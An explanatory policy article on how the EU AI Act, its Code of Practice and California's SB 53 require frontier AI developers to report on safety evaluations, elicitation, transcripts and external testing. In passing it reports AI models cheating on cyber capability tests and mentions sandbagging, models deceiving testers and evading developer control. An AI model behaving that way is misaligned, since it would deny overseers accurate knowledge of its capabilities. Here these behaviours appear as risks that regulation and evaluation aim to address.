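# How the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 make AI developers report on their safety evaluations

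## Why laws ask how AI safety tests were run

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) require companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to report on how they assess and limit severe risks. The EU adopted its law in 2024 and California followed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Companies must make part of this information public and report the rest only to government. Much of the information is about how developers tested whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

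AI safety tests, or safety evaluations, can take several forms. In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests and concentrates on benchmarks. Developers publish test results in documents called model reports, model cards or system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines these as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for newly deployed models.

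A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is fairly easy to interpret, since a model that answers the questions can presumably answer them for other people too. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model's safeguards made it refuse. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell which from published reports. This matters because developers rely on low scores when they conclude that a model needs no extra safeguards.

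### How much the set-up matters

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the leading companies. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, having it produce several answers and picking the best, and using software that lets it work through a task in steps. AISI estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

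The most careful measurements come from the same institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five hard benchmarks. In every run, the model had a large budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, it was told after each submission whether it was right. The paper compares the score at the usual budget with the score at the full budget, and the score on the first submission with the best score from later ones. The gains below are in points, averaged across models and both kinds of run.

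| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
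| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by factors of 1.11 to 1.71. Larger budgets helped a great deal on two benchmarks and hardly at all on the other three. These results are averages, and models differed widely. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems. So a reader who knows that a developer tested with a small budget cannot apply a standard correction to the score. None of the five benchmarks measures hazardous biology, so the sizes of these gains do not carry over to it directly. In earlier cybersecurity data reused for the study, all ten models tested on a set of hacking challenges were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

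One reasonable objection to counting repeated attempts is that a model told after each try whether it was right gets help that a real user might be unable to give. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received that feedback and 9.3 when it did not. The scoring rule was also generous, since one correct submission was enough. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The higher and lower scores can both be right because they measure different things, so a reader has to know which the developer measured. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the same criticism of single scores, which don't show how much computing the tester allowed.

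Tests can also go wrong for reasons other than budgets. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff reviewed 6,390 logs of test runs and found refusals and faults in tool use, either of which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. A model can also score too high by cheating on a task it cannot do. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

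### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model with 200 questions on hazardous biology. Its safety framework, the standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, sets a threshold of 50%, or 100 correct answers. If the model scores above that threshold, the developer must add safeguards before release.

The testers first give the model one attempt at each question and no tools. It gets 76 right, or 38%. They then give it a search tool and ten attempts at each question, and count a question as solved if any of the ten answers is correct. Now it solves 114, or 57%. The same model, on the same questions, scores well under the threshold in the first test and over it in the second.

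Part of the difference comes from allowing more tries. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly on one try, it has a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries. The gap is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. With 200 questions, the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) is about 3.5 percentage points for either score, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 45% for the first and 50% to 64% for the second. However, the higher score only just clears the threshold, and a careful developer would mention that.

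Which number matters more depends on which users the developer is worried about. The 38% is closer to what a casual user would get, and the 57% is closer to what a determined user could get, although that user would have no answer key for picking the right answer out of ten. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing such results side by side, and give the example of an invented model that scores 47%, 53% or 64% depending on the elicitation.

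If the developer publishes only "38%, below our threshold", a reader would need eight facts to judge the claim:

1. The score itself, and whether it is an average over several runs or the best of them, with its margin of error.
2. The model version. Developers sometimes test an early version, or one with safeguards switched on that refuses the questions. The effect is hard to guess: in two chemical and biological tests that OpenAI reported, the version with safeguards did better than the one without.
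3. The elicitation: prompts, tools, number of attempts and any further training for the test.
4. The number of runs, and how many the developer dropped. A crashed tool is a good reason to drop a run and an awkward score is a bad one.
5. The time allowed, both for the model to work on each question and for the testers to improve their methods.
6. Whether the threshold moved. If the developer raised it from 50% to 60% after seeing the 57%, a failure became a pass.
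7. The access that outside testers had. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, ask for the length and depth of that access, whether the developer paid the testers, and whether it limited what they could disclose.
8. Sample transcripts, which show whether the model tried and failed, refused, or struggled with a broken tool.

All but the first of these mostly concern how the developer ran the test. The list is short by the field's standards, since McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria for a single kind of benchmark.

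### Results and conduct

Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 38% with one attempt and no tools. Once the model is on the market, outsiders can sometimes check that result by putting the same questions to it. But the questions may be private, and the released version may differ from the tested one. Bommasani and colleagues also report that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research. If the company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of such models if no outside party can check.

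A developer might report that it ran a test six times, dropped no runs and fixed the threshold in advance. An outsider can't verify these claims by examining the released model. If an outsider repeats the test and gets 42%, a little higher than the developer's result, the developer may have honestly reported six runs that happened to come out low, or it may have run the test a dozen times and kept only the six lowest scores. Further tests also can't show whether the developer chose the 50% threshold before it saw the results. The evidence for that is in logs, drafts and messages, and in the memories of the people who were there.

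How a developer ran a safety test matters even if others can repeat it, because they can do so only after release, when the developer has already acted on its own result. For models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, release often can't be undone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

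### Who could check

The case for checking what AI developers report comes from other industries, though developers probably tell the truth most of the time. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Bommasani and colleagues draw similar lessons from tobacco and oil, but say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

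Four groups could do the checking. The first is the public (researchers, journalists and anyone else outside the company and the government). They are numerous and independent, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that such people are often the first to notice a technology's harms. However, they know only what the developer publishes about its conduct.

A regulator can demand records that a company would never publish. The public then has to trust the regulator's judgment of them, and people disagree about whether that is enough.

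An outside evaluator hired by a developer may get to work with the model before release, but on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues write that these terms are usually set in one-off contracts that the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose independent auditing with deep access to confidential material. They doubt that publication alone would be enough, because some details are legitimately secret and many take an expert to interpret.

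Employees who ran the tests, or watched a colleague run them, can know without any special access how the tests were done, for example that the team discarded three runs. Speaking up may end an employee's career, which is why these laws also cover whistleblowers.

### From voluntary reports to law

Developers first published model reports voluntarily. The Biden administration and the G7 then encouraged the practice by securing company commitments that included public transparency reports, and developers made further promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Disclosure remained patchy, however. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about measures to address them.

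The EU legislated first. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act relatively vague on how companies should comply. The European Commission added detail in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act. Signatories must give the regulator a report on each covered model and define their risk tiers in advance. CSET calls the second requirement critical because it stops a company from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release. CSET also regrets how little of the reporting reaches the public.

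California's first bill, SB 1047, went well beyond reporting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required safety protocols before training began, a means of shutting a model down, and safeguards subject to outside audit. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence about what AI systems can do, and he convened a group of experts to provide that basis.

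The experts' final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify". It argued that the state should draw on what developers disclose, because they know their technology best, and that other people must be able to validate their claims. The report endorsed no bill, but three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around its advice. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new version as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that all of them compete on equal terms.

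That month's draft of SB 53 called on developers to publish how much access outside testers had before release and for how long, what constraints they placed on those testers, and how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to add yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted law requires a published framework and reports but does not directly mandate third-party evaluation, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes.

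That leaves open who verifies the evidence. The 2025 report often favoured public disclosure, with confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor in some cases. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify*, by a Carnegie Endowment team that included Ziosi (2026), described the approach as companies disclosing their evidence and government bodies verifying it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
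| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes the working group |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| 9 July 2025 | Senator Wiener expands SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |

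## The EU Model Report and what it must say about evaluations

The AI Act covers AI model testing in a few sentences. Most of the reporting rules that would help a regulator judge how a developer ran a test are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose not to sign.

### What the Act itself requires

The Act's duties on safety testing apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) has such capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, has two weeks to notify the Commission.

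Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks. Under Article 53, it must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and provide this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

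Section 2 of Annex XI lists what that documentation must contain. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. The provider must describe in detail its "evaluation strategies" and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe in detail its internal or external adversarial testing.

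The Annex does not mention elicitation, the number of attempts, discarded runs or what access outside testers had. A conscientious provider would include these in a "detailed description", but a provider could argue that it doesn't have to. Providers must hand over the documentation only when an authority requests it, which may be long after release. Neither article requires anyone to publish test results. The only document Article 53 makes providers publish is a summary of the content they used for training.

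The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but left Articles 53 and 55 as they were. Its only change to this part of the Act was to remove the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

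According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The legal status of the Code

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments and divides each into numbered "measures". The European Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

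Articles 53 and 55 reserve the presumption of compliance with the Act for companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Until such a standard appears, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. People often say that signatories get the presumption too, but the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the Code's statement of objectives says that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the AI Office could therefore find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the law.

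Signatories mostly gain convenience. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign show that they intend to adhere to the Code and benefit from "streamlined compliance". The Commission also promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would give.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though the Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most signatories are smaller companies, and the Commission notes that the safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers,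 so far fewer than 21 companies are likely writing Model Reports. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI publicly set out how its safety work lines up with the Code two days before enforcement began.

Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These companies have the same Article 55 duties as everyone else if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not define, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. The Code is the obvious standard for comparison, but a company that hasn't signed it has not promised to send the AI Office a Model Report, attach sample transcripts or bring in outside testers.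 Its reporting duties come from the few sentences in Article 55 and Annex XI.

### The safety framework

A signatory must first write what the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The framework has to define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk. The Code makes tiers compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also explain which safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model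 that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

The AI Office can use the framework to check whether the developer in the invented biology test moved its threshold after seeing the score. Every update must come with a changelog, a version number and a date, so if a company raised a limit from 50% to 60% in the week of a bad result, the AI Office would have both versions. This works only if the framework states the 50% limit. A company might instead define the tier as "gives substantial help to a novice" and decide elsewhere what score counts as substantial.

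Signatories must also review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. The review must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Because companies report their own lapses, the AI Office learns of them only if the company notices them and reports them candidly.

### What the Model Report contains

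Signatories must write a Model Report for each model before they place it on the EU market, so a model used only in-house seems not to need one. However, each report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ, which gives the AI Office some advance information.

The report opens with a description of the model, how the company trained it, and the versions that it sells or uses. Measure 7.2 then requires the company to justify going ahead by explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margin, meaning the allowance it makes for error. Samwald and colleagues list "under-elicitation" among the uncertainties that the margin must cover. The developer in the invented example, whose model scored 38% with one attempt and no tools, would have to explain why a score 12 points below 50% leaves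 enough margin when better elicitation raised the same model's score by 19 points.

The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For the biology test, the justification might fail if users gained access to a good scientific search tool. This helps a regulator because the company commits in advance to what would change its mind. Finally, the company must describe how it made the decision, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced it.

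The evidence comes under Measure 7.3. Signatories must provide all results of evaluations that are "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with descriptions of:

- how they conducted the evaluations;
- the tests and tasks involved;
- how they scored them;
- how they elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines (where applicable), across versions of the model, and across different evaluation settings.

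A human baseline is the score people get on the same test. It helps show whether 57% on a set of biology questions is the level of a student or a specialist. In the invented example, the comparison across settings matters even more, because it would put the 38% and the 57% next to each other. A separate point in the same measure requires comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". A company that had tested only a version that refuses dangerous questions could not make that comparison.

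This is much more than Annex XI requires, and it covers most of what a reader would need, but it leaves two gaps. The company initially decides which results are "relevant", and the measure does not mention discarded runs. If a company ran a test nine times and kept six of the runs, a full description of how it conducted the evaluation ought to include this, but omitting it would not contradict any explicit item on the list.

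### What five transcripts can reveal

Signatories must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that other people can interpret the results independently. For a model that works through tasks in many steps, a sample can be the whole log of one attempt.

The chance that five random transcripts include a problem depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction *p* of all transcripts shows it, the chance that at least one of *n* random transcripts does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a problem in 1% of transcripts, five samples give a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%. A 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once requires 299 samples, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is just over 298.

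| Share of transcripts with the problem | Chance that five samples show it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

Five samples are therefore good for catching very common faults. If a safeguard made the model refuse half the questions, the AI Office would almost certainly see at least one refusal. But five clean transcripts are weak evidence that rarer problems are absent. Even a problem that affected 45% of all transcripts would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

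Whether five samples are enough depends on what the regulator is looking for. A fault that greatly lowers the average score has to be common, so it will usually appear in five samples. A fault in 1% of runs would hardly change the average, but rare events can matter for other reasons. A model that completes a dangerous procedure once in a hundred tries may be a serious risk if a user can try a hundred times. A model that occasionally deceives its testers may be a serious risk too.

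The formula assumes that the pool of transcripts is large. If there are only 200 transcripts and two are bad, five samples still have about a 5% chance of including a bad one, but 155 samples are enough for a 95% chance. Samples also add up across evaluations. If the same fault affected 1% of transcripts in each of 20 evaluations, the AI Office would have 100 samples, five from each, and a 63% chance of seeing the fault.

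Two other provisions in the Code help with rare problems. The company must include any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw misses them. This covers the one dangerous success in a hundred, provided that the company found it and recognised its importance. The AI Office can also ask afterwards for a "sufficiently large number" of random samples. By the arithmetic above, 300 would be a reasonable request for a test where a 1% problem matters. A team can easily read that many, since AISI staff reviewed more than 6,000 logs for a single study.

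More samples would not reveal runs that the company discarded, because the company chooses the samples. If it discards three of nine runs and picks at random from the other six, the samples will fairly represent those six but include nothing from the three it discarded. The AI Office would have to ask specifically for the discarded runs.

### Reports on and from the testers

The Model Report must describe the access and other resources that the company gave to its internal testing teams and to independent external evaluators. The company can instead arrange for the external evaluators to send their part of this information directly to the AI Office at the same time as the report. That seems better for a regulator, because evaluators have little reason to overstate their access if, for example, they had only four days with the model and couldn't test the version without safeguards.

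Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports by its external evaluators and to explain why it chose those evaluators, or justify using none. The company has to provide the reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The confidentiality limit could work against evaluators, since developers largely set the terms on which outsiders test their models. A contract that kept an evaluator's findings secret from everyone might give the company a reason to leave them out of the report. The AI Office would still know that an evaluator had been involved and could ask about the findings.

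Under Measure 7.5, companies must also report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. One example in the Code is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which makes the model harder to monitor.

### Delivery and updates

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may not redact anything unless national security law requires it. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

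Under this timetable, a company can deliver the report on the day of the launch, so the AI Office has no set period to review it before release. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Code does not require it to wait for the AI Office to agree.

Measure 7.7 even lets the company deliver most of the report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. It can send the test results, the descriptions of how it obtained them, the sample transcripts and the external reports later. For those three weeks, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without the evidence for it, while the public is already using the model. If the model's weights are downloadable, the evidence could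 arrive too late to make any difference.

A company must update the report when it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. Such reasons include a serious incident, further training, access to new tools, and an increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. A better testing method can also be a reason if it shows that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, which is sensible because scores depend so much on the test set-up. If the company's own change to the model triggers an update, it must complete the update and a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

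For its most capable models, the company must send an updated report at least every six months, even without such grounds. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Each update comes with a changelog, as framework updates do.

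### How good the tests have to be

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, because even a fully described test can be a poor one.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from errors of method. A company might show this with large enough samples, significance tests, repeated runs under different conditions, close inspection of transcripts, and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data. It may also choose other methods. Reporting a margin of error is one way to meet the standard, but no measure requires one for every score.

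External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. To show this, a company can document where its test environment differs from the real world. Answering two hundred written questions about biology, for instance, differs a good deal from laboratory work.

Reproducibility means others could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Successful replication by independent researchers would be good evidence of this. But the drafters also accept a company securely releasing its data, code and documentation to the AI Office, so it can meet the standard without letting the public repeat the test.

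The rules on elicitation are the most demanding part. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out what the model can do, and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what misusers in the relevant risk scenario could achieve, as well as the tools and software the company expects people to use with the model.

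In the invented example, this standard would mostly settle which score matters. One attempt without tools might be enough for a scenario with a casual user, but not for one with a determined group. However, the company writes the scenarios. Samwald and colleagues require them to be "appropriate" in number and detail, so a company could still assume fairly weak criminals. Since the scenario determines how hard the testers have to try, it deserves as much of the AI Office's attention as the score.

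Appendix 3 also says that the people who run the tests need relevant expertise, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Companies must give them engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the results. Testers also need enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is guidance and not a fixed minimum, but a company that gave its testers only five days would probably need to explain why.

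During development, companies may run "lighter-touch" evaluations that do not have to meet the requirements of Appendix 3. Those requirements apply to the full assessment, which a company must complete before it puts the model on the market.

### When outsiders must test the model

Companies must also have independent external evaluators test the model to the same standard, with adequate access, information and time. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It is unclear when a fee becomes financial dependence. Presumably a testing firm with many clients would qualify, and one that depends on a single developer for its income would not.

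A company needs no outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. After a failed search, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This second exception is hard to avoid because qualified testers are scarce, but it depends on a judgment by the company that benefits from it. The AI Office can at least check the dates of the call and read the company's justification in the Model Report.

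After a model is released, Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. They also may not block publication of findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These rules partly address the concern of Bommasani and colleagues that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research.

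### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

A company that releases a smaller or cheaper variant of a model it has already assessed would learn little from repeating the full assessment. Appendix 2 therefore reduces the duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model".

A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or has gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model, which the Code presumes if the company developed it. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

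The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

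A company that relies on this exemption must still write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it. But it does not need outside evaluators, before or after release, and it can skip the six-monthly updates. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company does not have to publish a summary of the report either.

The exemption's weak point is the benchmark comparison, because a new model will look no more capable than the old one if testers fail to bring out its full capabilities. To reduce this risk, the Code applies its general rules on evaluations to these benchmarks and requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty. Some old models may also be unreliable points of comparison, since a model released before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment. Flagship models should rarely benefit from the exemption, because companies release them for doing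 better than their predecessors.

### Records for the regulator and a summary for the public

Companies must also keep records that are more detailed than the report, in case the AI Office asks for them. Under Measure 10.1, these records must describe in detail the model's architecture, how the company builds the model into products, the evaluations with their results and strategies, and the safeguards. These requirements closely follow Annex XI. Companies must keep the records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

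Companies also have to keep track of their "processes, measures, and key decisions" in assessing risk. This is probably the provision in the Code most likely to expose a moved threshold or a decision to drop three runs. But it does not specify raw logs, drafts or internal messages, and companies can wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the information, which will then be their own account of what happened. The AI Office can demand documents and fine companies, but it has to know what to ask for.

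The public gets far less information. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may remove anything that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to explain how the company ran the tests.

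The table applies these rules to the eight facts a reader would need to judge a claim such as "38%, below our threshold".

| Fact | What the AI Office receives | What a published summary must include |
|---|---|---|
| Score and margin of error | All relevant results; a margin of error is one way to show validity | A high-level description of the results |
| Model version | A description of the versions, with scores compared across them | Nothing specific |
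| Elicitation | A description | Nothing specific |
| Number of runs, and how many were dropped | Not listed separately; part of how the company conducted the test | Nothing specific |
| Time allowed | Part of the resources given to testers | Nothing specific |
| Whether the threshold moved | Dated versions of the framework, with changelogs | A summary of the framework and its updates |
| Access of outside testers | A description, from the company or the testers | Nothing specific |
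| Sample transcripts | At least five per evaluation, and more on request | Nothing specific |

Even the right-hand column is uncertain, because it applies only if publication is necessary. The Code does not specify who decides this, so in practice the company makes the first judgment. The wording supports two readings. One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, since outside researchers can find mistakes that the company and the AI Office have missed. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the full report, so publishing a summary would add nothing to safety.

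Companies can publish more than this. Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver the full Model Report to the AI Office.

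## California's SB 53 and the published transparency report

Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the detailed account of a developer's testing and the public may get a summary. SB 53 relies much more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a transparency report. They do not have to give California a fuller version of either, so the public sees as much of these documents as the state does. However, the company decides most of what goes into them.

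### Which companies and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets one threshold for models and another for companies. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the figure in the EU's Act. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including when a company builds on an older model. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

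Only large developers have to report on their testing. Smaller ones have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. The revenue threshold for large developers was originally $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the week the bill passed.

No Californian agency can designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, although the European Commission can. By January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and the Legislature then decides. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company. This is often difficult now because developers seldom publish how much computing they used.

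SB 53 is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
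- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This list omits harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A company could therefore argue that a test of textbook biology reveals little about catastrophic risk.

### The published framework

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, and five of them bear directly on testing:

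- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

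The other five are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents, and internal governance.

The word "approaches" leaves companies a lot of discretion. A company that writes "we use outside testers when we judge it useful" has described its approach to third parties. According to the committee's analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that a company could answer that it uses no third parties. A company could also define its biology threshold in words instead of as a score, as it could under the EU Code.

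If the company does publish a number, it can't quietly change it, because it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. In the invented biology example, anyone could see that the threshold had risen from 50% to 60%, whereas under the EU Code only the AI Office is sure to have both versions. However, the 30 days start when the change is made, so the company could release the model before publishing its justification. If it did, it would risk a claim that it had broken the framework still on its website.

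### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report has to summarise:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators;
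4. any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

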